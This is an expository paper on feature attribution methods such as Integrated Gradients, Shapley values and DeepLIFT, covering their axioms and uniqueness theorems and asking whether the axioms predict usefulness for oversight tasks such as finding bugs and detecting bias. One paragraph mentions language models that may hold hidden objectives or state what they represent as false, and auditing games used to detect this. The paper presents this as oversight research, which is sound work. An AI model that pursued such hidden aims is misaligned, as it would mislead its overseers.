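# Do Axioms Predict Which Interpretability Methods Help Oversight?

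## Attribution methods, the axioms and the tasks of oversight

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a single input by scoring how much each feature of that input contributed to it. The features may be the entries on a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. Two methods often give sharply different scores for the same prediction (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Many papers therefore justify a method by the axioms it satisfies, which are formal properties such as having scores that sum to the model's output. People who oversee AI systems have more practical tasks, such as finding out whether a model contains a bug or treats one group of applicants unfairly. Whether methods with better axioms also do better at these tasks is an empirical question,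 and answering it requires exact definitions of the methods, the axioms and the tasks.

### What an attribution is

Imagine a bank that scores loan applications with a model of three features: income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and postcode. The model computes

score = 0.5 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

and makes no use of the postcode. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 0.4, and the bank turns her down. How much did each feature contribute? The question needs a point of comparison, the baseline. An average applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, scores 0.7, so the refused applicant falls short by 0.3. Her lower income accounts for 0.01 × (30 − 40) = −0.1 of the gap, her higher debt for −0.02 × (20 − 10) = −0.2, and her postcode for nothing. The numbers −0.1, −0.2 and 0 are an attribution.

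Changing the baseline changes the scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests that a refused applicant may learn more from a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then score zero, and the whole gap is attributed to features she can change. The baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, such as all past applicants, and the method then averages over them.

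What a feature contributed to an output is different from how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, a slow one that grows by a factor of 1.05 over ten years and a fast one that grows by a factor of 10. An extra dollar returns more in the fast investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the slow investment and $1,000 into the fast one, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the slow one. Some attribution methods measure the effect of small changes and others measure contributions, which complicates any comparison between them.

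### The methods

Local methods depend only on the model's behavior near the input. The plain gradient scores feature i by the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output F changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, which evens out erratic jumps in the gradient. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It perturbs the input, records the outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to the perturbed copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

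Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

Other methods apply only to neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units. The most common unit is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Software computes gradients by working backward through the layers, and guided backpropagation changes this backward pass by discarding any negative signal that reaches a ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backward layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records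 the difference in each unit's activation. It then replaces each derivative in the backward pass with a ratio of these differences.

Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In practice a sum approximates the integral, and they found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of its exact value.

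The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the cost of a joint service among the players who use it. Treat the features as players, add them one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in output it causes on arrival. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The value function v gives the model's output when only some features count as present. Someone has to choose v, because a model has no natural output for half a loan application. With a fixed baseline, the absent features take their baseline values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg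 and Lee (2017) instead define SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley tools, using a conditional average, which is the mean output over cases that share the values of the present features. To make the computation feasible, they allow the assumption that features are independent, which amounts to filling in the absent features with values from random past cases. Because n features form 2ⁿ groups, most tools also sample.

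IG and the Shapley value can give different attributions even with the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

### The axioms

Write Aᵢ(x, x′, F) for the score of feature i when a method explains model F at input x against baseline x′. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, state the usual axioms formally:

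- Completeness: A₁ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′). The scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. The Shapley literature calls this efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call their version local accuracy.
- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0. A feature that changed the output on its own gets some credit.
- Dummy: if F does not depend on xᵢ, then Aᵢ = 0. Features the function ignores get nothing.
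- Linearity: A(x, x′, aF + bG) = aA(x, x′, F) + bA(x, x′, G). The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ. Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: if F(x) = G(x) for every x, then F and G get the same scores, however differently their internals are arranged.

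Completeness does not imply sensitivity for every method. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that it did, and Lundstrom and colleagues corrected them. For example, a method that always assigns the entire difference in output to feature 1 is complete, but it assigns zero to feature 2 even when only feature 2 has changed. Completeness does imply sensitivity for IG, because IG assigns zero to any feature at its baseline value.

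Implementation invariance is the least intuitive of the axioms. The reason for wanting it is that two training runs can arrive at the same function with different weights, and an explanation of the function ought not to vary with such accidents. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks to show how it fails:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

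The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), IG gives the features 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. DeepLIFT also violates two other axioms on functions built from f and g. The network f − g outputs zero everywhere, so both features are dummies, yet DeepLIFT scores them −0.5 and 0.5. The function f(x₁, x₃) + g(x₂, x₃) is symmetric in x₁ and x₂, but at (3, 3, 1) DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of 2.

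### A worked example

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), again from Sundararajan and colleagues, distinguishes many of the methods when the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, like a loan score that stops rising above a certain income. The output increases by 1 between baseline and input, so completeness requires the only feature to have a score of exactly 1.

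The gradient at x = 2 is 0, because the function is flat there, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods break sensitivity. An applicant approved because of a high income would be shown a score of 0 for income. IG averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, where the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1. The Shapley value is f(2) − f(0) = 1. For DeepLIFT, the ReLU's input falls by 2 while its output falls by 1, so the ratio is ½ and the score is ½ × 2 = 1. Guided backpropagation gives 0. LRP in its common form also gives 0, since Ancona and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only non-linear units are ReLUs.

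SmoothGrad does little better than the gradient. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 2 per cent of the noisy copies land on the sloping part, so the average gradient is about 0.02. LIME's result depends on how far from the input it samples, and its samples may all stay in the flat region. IG can also be inaccurate if its sum uses too few steps. Twenty evenly spaced steps give 0.9 here (counting the slope at the corner as 0), a hundred give 0.98, and a single step taken at the input gives 0, because one-step IG with a zero baseline is gradient times input.

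### Which methods satisfy which axioms

In the table below, "Yes†" marks an axiom that holds for the exact formula but can fail when sampling or a finite sum is used to approximate it. "Depends" means that whether the axiom holds depends on a convention or the type of network. The entries for the gradient and SmoothGrad refer to the signed versions; versions that take absolute values do not satisfy linearity.

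| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × input | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes† | Yes |
| LIME (tabular data) | No | No | Yes† | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
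| LRP | Depends | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| DeepLIFT | Depends | Depends | No | Yes | No | No |
| IG | Yes† | Yes† | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | Yes† | Yes | Yes† | Yes | Yes† | Yes |
| SHAP, conditional average | Yes† | Not defined | No | Depends | Depends | Yes |

LRP's row depends on how the method treats biases, the constants built into a network's units. If the biases absorb part of the relevance, LRP in a ReLU network equals gradient times input, so it is implementation-invariant but incomplete. If the input features receive all the relevance, the scores normally sum to the output, but the networks f and g get different scores. DeepLIFT is complete unless the network multiplies activations together, as Ancona and colleagues show for the gates in recurrent networks. The attention layers of language models also multiply activations.

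*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, in theory, LIME gives a weight of exactly zero to features the model doesn't use. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) finds that these weights are close to zero when the number of samples is large, and that an unlucky choice of LIME's settings can also give zero to a feature that matters. LIME is linear only without a penalty or a selection step that drops features, and its symmetry depends on the data it samples from.

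IG has the cleanest row, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give short proofs for four of its entries. They also note that IG is undefined in some cases. For example, it is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the partial derivatives do not exist along that line.

The bottom row matters most for anyone checking fairness. Suppose applicants from one postcode tend to have low incomes. Learning the postcode then lowers the expected score, so conditional SHAP assigns the postcode a share of the refusal even though the model never reads it. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature. They also say that conditional SHAP breaks linearity, but their example gives each part of a sum only the features that part uses.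 Linearity holds if every part is given the same list of features, because averages are linear. Symmetry holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data.

Approximations can break axioms as well as reduce accuracy. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, works through the network piece by piece. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, it gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first. The exact Shapley value is ⅓ for each feature. Published tables also differ from the one above in places. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with its usual rule as implementation-invariant, although f and g are a counterexample, and list the gradient as lacking symmetry, although it is symmetric by definition.

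### The tasks of oversight

Oversight means checking whether an AI system behaves as it should, and finding out why when it does not. Attribution methods could help with four parts of it.

Finding bugs means finding faults in the code, the architecture or the training data, including mislabelled examples. Sundararajan and colleagues ran IG on a network that predicts the activity of molecules and saw that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, because the architecture failed to combine the features of atoms with those of their bonds. IG led them to a real bug, but they report no results from a rival method on the same network, so we cannot tell from this case whether the axioms contributed to the discovery.

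Detecting bias means finding that a model treats people differently on improper grounds. A related problem is spurious features, which are inputs the model uses but should not, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In a minor example, IG revealed that a model that classifies questions by answer type treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

One oversight task is to use an explanation to predict how the model will behave when its inputs change, such as whether the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed half as much. Completeness gives limited help here because it fixes the sum of the scores only when every feature returns to its baseline. Ancona and colleagues consider a stricter property, under which the scores of any group of n features sum to the change in output when that group is removed. None of the methods they compare has this property for every n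 unless the model behaves linearly.

Detecting deception or hidden objectives mainly concerns language models, which may produce statements they internally represent as false or pursue an aim their developers did not intend. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model and investigators try to find it. The six axioms apply to scores for input features, but evidence of a hidden objective may lie in a model's internal activations, so how far the axioms apply to this task, if at all, is an open question.

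In each of these tasks, success can be checked against something outside the explanation, such as whether the bug exists or whether the loan would have been approved. Faithfulness metrics, by contrast, automatically score how well an explanation matches the model, without a user or a task. Some of them largely restate axioms. Sarpong and Commey observe that completeness can serve as a metric, and that methods satisfying the axiom pass trivially. A high score on such a metric is therefore not evidence that the axiom is useful. Sarpong and Commey add that tests with domain experts on deployed tasks remain rare, though these are often the most relevant to decisions.

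### What it would mean for axioms to predict usefulness

If an axiom predicts usefulness, two testable claims should hold. Methods that satisfy the axiom should score higher on oversight tasks than methods that do not. And changing a method so that it no longer satisfies the axiom, while keeping everything else as nearly equal as possible, should lower its performance.

Comparing methods is easy, but the results are hard to interpret because methods that satisfy one axiom tend to satisfy others. In their exact forms, IG and the fixed-baseline Shapley value satisfy all six axioms, while guided backpropagation satisfies none. If IG beats the plain gradient at finding a spurious feature, the reason might be completeness, sensitivity, or the use of a baseline, which is a design choice rather than an axiom. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs automatically satisfies implementation invariance,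 so that axiom's value can be tested only by comparing methods that use the network's internals.

Comparisons between closely matched methods are more informative. Gradient times input and zero-baseline IG match on dummy, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance, but differ on completeness and sensitivity. DeepLIFT approximates IG in many networks but doesn't satisfy three of the axioms that IG does. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy the dummy axiom, while conditional Shapley values do not. If the method in each pair that satisfies an axiom consistently did better on tasks with known answers, that would be good evidence for the axiom. If the two methods did equally well, that would count against it, provided some explanation did better than none on the task.

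## What the uniqueness theorems prove

Designers of attribution methods usually defend them with a uniqueness theorem, a proof that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms, and seldom with matched comparisons on a task. IG and the Shapley value each have such theorems, yet they give different attributions. The proofs show how both can be unique, and how much a user still has to choose once the axioms are settled.

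### Why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms

By 2017 researchers had ways to test attribution methods on data. One test randomly changed the values of a picture's highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the model's output fell, since a good method should find the pixels that most affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the output could fall simply because the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data. Another test used pictures in which people had drawn a box around the object, and measured how much of the attribution lay inside the box. But a network may also rely on the surroundings. In Sundararajan and colleagues' picture of a cabbage butterfly, IG gave credit to the leaf as well as the insect, and a tester cannot tell from this whether IG is wrong or the network uses the leaf.

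They could not think of a test that separated a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altered inputs. Axioms offered a way around this problem, because a mathematician can prove that a method satisfies an axiom without knowing what any particular model does. But an experimenter who deliberately plants a fault in a model knows what the model relies on, and can check a method against that.

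The paper also demonstrates IG on real networks. On a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, positive at the edges and negative inside. In a translation model, IG traced the German "morgen" mostly to "morning". In a chemistry model, IG attributed 46 per cent of the prediction for one molecule to bonded pairs of atoms and −3 per cent to all other pairs. For object recognition, the paper shows IG's pictures beside those from gradient times input and says IG's better reflect the distinctive features of the image.

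Only that last comparison is between methods, and the reader makes it by eye. Nobody had to find a fault or predict an output with one method and then another. As with the bug that IG exposed in a chemistry network, the results may be informative, but they are no evidence that the axioms make them so.

### From axioms to paths

The argument for IG first narrows the field to a family called path methods and then picks one member. A path method chooses a route from the baseline to the input and follows it in tiny steps. At each step, every feature receives credit for the change in output that its own movement causes. For a route γ(t) that starts at x′ when t = 0 and ends at x when t = 1, the score is

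Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

IG is the path method whose route is a straight line. All path methods satisfy completeness because the small changes in the function's output along the route add up to the total change. They satisfy the dummy axiom because the derivative with respect to an unused feature is zero, linearity because derivatives and integrals are linear, and implementation invariance because the derivatives depend only on the function.

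Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed the converse, that only path methods satisfy these four axioms. They took this from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing costs. In Friedman's setting, several parties order quantities of a service and F is the total bill. A larger order never lowers the bill, the bill is zero if nobody orders anything, and no party's share may be negative. Under those conditions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of path methods with monotone routes, meaning routes on which no feature backtracks.

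Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Raising a feature can lower a network's output, so negative scores must be possible. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the converse is then false, because routes that backtrack also satisfy the axioms. A small case makes this concrete. Let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and take a route that overshoots:

- Raise x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ is 0. The output stays at 0, so x₁ earns nothing.
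- Raise x₂ from 0 to 1. The output climbs to 2, and x₂ earns 2.
- Bring x₁ back from 2 to 1. The output drops to 1, and x₁ earns −1.

The scores −1 and 2 sum to 1, as completeness requires, and a method that uses such routes also satisfies the other three axioms. But the method gives x₁ a negative score even though raising x₁ never lowers the output here, which no average of monotone routes can do.

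Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity makes it possible to subtract the added function's scores. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along the network's corners, where derivatives do not exist.

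Even the repaired theorem allows infinitely many methods, because the weights in the average over routes can be chosen freely and may differ from one input to the next. IG and the fixed-baseline Shapley value are two of these methods. IG puts all the weight on one straight route, while the Shapley value spreads it evenly over n! routes, each of which changes the features one at a time in a different order.

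### From paths to the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues added symmetry to pick out IG, and claimed that the straight line is the only route that satisfies it. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the idea with the product x₁x₂. For a route from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the route within the unit square, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires each area to be 1/2. The diagonal meets this requirement, but a route that bulges to one side does not. A route that weaves across the diagonal could still pass this test, so the general proof uses a function that changes only on the stretch where one feature is ahead of the other. A later stretch then cannot cancel the difference.

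Lerma and Lucas found several faults in the original argument. The function in the proof had two conflicting values in part of its domain, so they replaced it. The proof of completeness assumed only that the model is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere, which is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas supplied sufficient conditions that common networks meet, provided derivatives exist along almost all of the route.

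A more serious fault is that symmetry does not make IG unique. The axiom restricts the route only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas gave a rule that takes the straight line where symmetry applies and a curve elsewhere, so it satisfies the axiom without being IG. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to prefer it.

A simpler rule of the same kind, smallest-change-first, moves features in order from the smallest change to the largest and moves tied features together. Nobody would recommend this method, but it satisfies all six axioms of the 2017 programme. It satisfies completeness, sensitivity, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance because it is a monotone path method. It also satisfies symmetry because interchangeable features with equal values always move together.

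Smallest-change-first is flawed because its order depends on units. Expressing an income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes the change look a thousand times larger and can move income from first place to last. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude such methods with an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They prove that IG is the only method with a single monotone route that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. In the proof, changing units and zero points turns any baseline into (0, …, 0) and any input that differs from it in every feature into (1, …, 1), so the same route, rescaled and shifted to fit, must serve for all such pairs. All the features have equal values at each of those two points, so symmetry applies to every pair of features and the route must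 be the diagonal.

The restriction to a single route is essential, because the Shapley value also satisfies both axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues knew in 2017 that averaging over routes would admit the Shapley value. Their reasons for preferring IG were sensible but practical, and did not come from the axioms. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. Even one ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than IG needs. They also suspected that the Shapley value could be misleading because it depends on mixtures of input and baseline, and the network may never have been trained on anything like them.

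### Shapley's theorem

Lloyd Shapley's earlier theorem, from 1953, has no comparable gap. It applies to any value function v that is 0 for the empty group of players. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates the result that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and anonymity. Anonymity is a form of symmetry under which players' names do not matter.

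The proof builds every value function from simple ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group T, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and get 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. With two players, any value function is a weighted sum of three such games:

v = v({1}) × u₁ + v({2}) × u₂ + [v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2})] × u₁₂

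Linearity then fixes the score of player 1 as v({1}) + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2})]. This is the player's value alone plus half of what the pair gains or loses by combining. The same construction works for any number of players.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) stresses that the Shapley value is unique only because it satisfies all the axioms at once. If any one is dropped, other methods also qualify. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value of each feature is ⅓. Without completeness, the Banzhaf value also qualifies, which weights every coalition equally and gives each feature ¼. Without symmetry, a rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 also qualifies, and it gives them 0, 0 and 1.

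The fixed-order rule also exposes an error in the theorem behind SHAP. Lundberg and Lee argued that symmetry was redundant, given completeness, a version of dummy called missingness, and consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every group, the feature's score doesn't fall. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that the fixed-order rule has all three properties but differs from the Shapley value. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a correct version that restores a form of symmetry.

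### One function, different answers

The methods singled out by the two theorems give different scores for the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. IG follows the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is the smaller value, so the minimum has slope 1 in x₁ and slope 0 in x₂. IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value uses only the outputs for the four groups of features. The output v is 0 for the empty group, 0 for each feature alone (because the absent one is set to 0) and 1 for both together. This is the unanimity game for the pair, so each feature gets ½.

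Both sets of scores sum to 1, and both methods satisfy dummy, linearity and symmetry. Both uniqueness theorems can hold because their axioms share names but apply to different objects. Shapley's symmetry axiom compares features through the value function, where these two are interchangeable, so it requires equal scores. The symmetry axiom used for IG compares features through the model and applies only if their values are equal. Here the values are 1 and 3, so the axiom does not require equal scores. Shapley's theorem also applies only to methods that work from v, whereas IG uses outputs at points between the baseline and the input, which v does not contain.

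Sundararajan and Najmi link the two methods by splitting each feature into many small slices and computing Shapley values with every slice as a separate player. As the slices get thinner, the paths traced by random orders concentrate around the diagonal, and for smooth functions the sum of each feature's slice values approaches its IG attribution. The two methods therefore apply the same principle to different players, and no fair-division axiom determines what the players should be.

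The table below gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ for three functions, all with a baseline of zero.

| Function and input | IG | Shapley value | Smallest-change-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) | 180, 36 | 170, 46 | 215, 1 |
| x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ |

For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, methods that satisfy all six axioms can give all the credit to x₁, all of it to x₂, or half to each.

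Further axioms can separate IG from the Shapley value. Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. In the second row of the table, IG satisfies this axiom (180 to 36 is 5 to 1) and the Shapley value does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only baseline method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. In another of their theorems, for smooth models, the deciding axiom is symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if the model is nowhere steeper in one feature than in another, the first feature's score per unit of change must not exceed the second's. In a third theorem, they specify the scores for products of powers, where IG divides credit in proportion to the exponents, and extend them to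 other smooth functions by approximation.

The deciding axiom for the Shapley value is demand monotonicity, which says that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. IG violates this axiom. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 3, IG gives x₁ a score of 2.9 when x₁ is 2.9, but a score of 0 when x₁ rises to 3.1, because x₂ is now the smaller value. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

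The uniqueness theorems turn a choice between methods into a choice between axioms, which people still have to make. The proportionality axiom comes from problems about dividing the returns on a joint investment, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems more sensible there than in machine learning. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists and recommend IG where its distinguishing axioms suit the application.

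### What remains free once the axioms are fixed

Every theorem so far takes the baseline or the value function as given. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) to show how much the scores depend on the baseline. From a baseline of (0, 0), IG scores the features ½ and ½. From (1, 0), it scores them 0 and 1, because only x₂ has changed. Both sets of scores satisfy the axioms, and each is correct for its baseline.

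The value function matters as much. In "The many Shapley values," Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result is meaningless in practice because so many published methods apply Shapley's formula to different value functions. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and seven of its ten features had a coefficient of zero. Shapley values with a fixed baseline scored those seven at zero, but conditional Shapley values, which average over patients who share the known features, did not.

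Tiny changes in the data can also change the conditional version's scores sharply. Suppose that a patient's exact blood pressure, weight and other measurements each occur only once in the data. Once any one of them is known, the only matching patient is the patient herself, so the first feature in an ordering gets all the credit. Every feature comes first equally often, so all ten receive the same score whatever the model computes. Adding a little noise to the measurements is enough to cause this. Treating nearly equal values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on what counts as nearly equal.

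Sundararajan and Najmi's paper also contains an accidental example. For min(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, it gives Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but the correct values for that baseline are ½ and ½. The printed values would be right for a different value function, in which an absent feature is left out of the minimum instead of being set to zero. Then x₁ alone has value 5, x₂ alone has value 1, and the pair has value 1. Both calculations satisfy Shapley's axioms, but x₂'s score is positive in one and negative in the other.

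Someone also has to choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of the same model's probability, log-odds and final yes-or-no decision. The explanations differed on which feature mattered most and even on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. A bank could therefore give different main reasons for the same refusal, depending on which output it explained, without violating an axiom.

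The choice of route is also still open to debate. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the straight line with routes that follow assumed causal links between features. It keeps most of IG's axioms but gives up one. Some of its proofs also need extra conditions on the causal links.

### When the model is nearly linear

A theorem from 2025 shows when these choices stop mattering. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from completeness, linearity and dummy (which they call sensitivity). They split a smooth model into a constant, a linear part and a remainder R that measures its curvature around a point x₀:

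F(z) = F(x₀) + ∇F(x₀) · (z − x₀) + R(z)

Linearity lets a method explain each part separately. The constant uses no features, so the dummy axiom gives every feature a score of zero for it. Each term in the linear part involves one feature, so dummy and completeness give feature i a score of ∂F/∂xᵢ(x₀) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, this is gradient times input. Two methods that satisfy the three axioms can therefore differ only in how they explain R.

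To bound that difference, they assume the attributions are stable, meaning that if two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their attributions differ by at most L × ε, for some constant L. With d features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the total size (Euclidean length) of the scores for the remainder is then at most L × d × M / 2, where M is the model's greatest curvature. When M is zero, the model is linear and every such method gives the same scores.

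For example, take the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.01x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Gradient times input gives each feature 1.01, while IG and the Shapley value both give 1.005. Gradient times input violates completeness because its attributions sum to 2.02 instead of 2.01, but no auditor would notice a difference that small.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because its stability condition holds for the fixed-baseline Shapley value, which is a weighted sum of outputs, but not for IG. For example, the function ε × sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −ε and ε, yet at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives its features scores of εk and −εk, which grow in size without limit as k increases. IG does stay close to gradient times input on nearly linear models, but for a different reason, which is that IG averages gradients and low curvature keeps those gradients similar.

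The result is harder to extend to ReLU networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the networks' corners. But the closer the smoothed network is to the original, the more sharply it turns at each corner, so M grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. Gradient times input and IG can differ on ReLU networks, as in the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where they give 0 and 1.

The theorem implies that, on a nearly linear model, a method that satisfies the axioms gives almost the same scores as one that violates completeness and sensitivity, so the axioms can hardly affect how well an auditor does. They can make a difference only on models with strong curvature or corners, where methods that satisfy all the axioms can also disagree with one another. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and dummy too restrictive and build their framework on linearity and a continuity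 condition.

### The case for axioms, and the missing step

The best argument for axioms is that they catch plain errors. If a change in income alone turned a refusal into an approval, a method that gives income a score of zero has failed, and the sensitivity axiom identifies the fault without an experiment. An axiom is also a property of the method, so a proof holds for every dataset and model in its scope, whereas a benchmark result may not carry over to the next model. Sarpong and Commey add that axioms explain disagreements between methods. Comparing two methods' axioms and settings can reveal that they answer different questions, which is more helpful than arguing about which picture looks right. Proofs can also show that seemingly different methods compute the same thing.

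Sundararajan and colleagues went further and claimed that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method itself. The minimum function is evidence against this broad claim. For this function, methods that satisfy all six axioms give (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), so the scores depend on the method as well as the model, and the axioms exclude only some artefacts.

None of the proofs links the axioms to a task. Their premises and conclusions concern only functions, inputs, baselines and scores. To conclude that IG helps an auditor find a biased model, we need the further empirical premise that scores with these properties make bias easier to find.

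Different tasks can favour different attributions. Suppose a credit score is the lower of two ratings, and an applicant has 1 for income and 3 for collateral. If she asks which rating to improve, IG's attribution of (1, 0) is the better guide, because only a higher income rating would help. If an auditor asks which ratings must be above zero for the score to be above zero, the Shapley attribution of (½, ½) is better, because setting either rating to zero brings the score to zero. The auditor could still misread ½ as the effect of removing one rating, which would lower the score by 1. Both methods satisfy the axioms in both situations, so the axioms cannot determine which one the applicant or the auditor should use.

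The list of axioms is not settled. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes a faster alternative to SHAP and proves it unique under five axioms. SHAP satisfies four of them but fails the fifth, which the paper calls information parsimony, when there are four or more features. Replacing some axioms with others therefore yields a different unique method.

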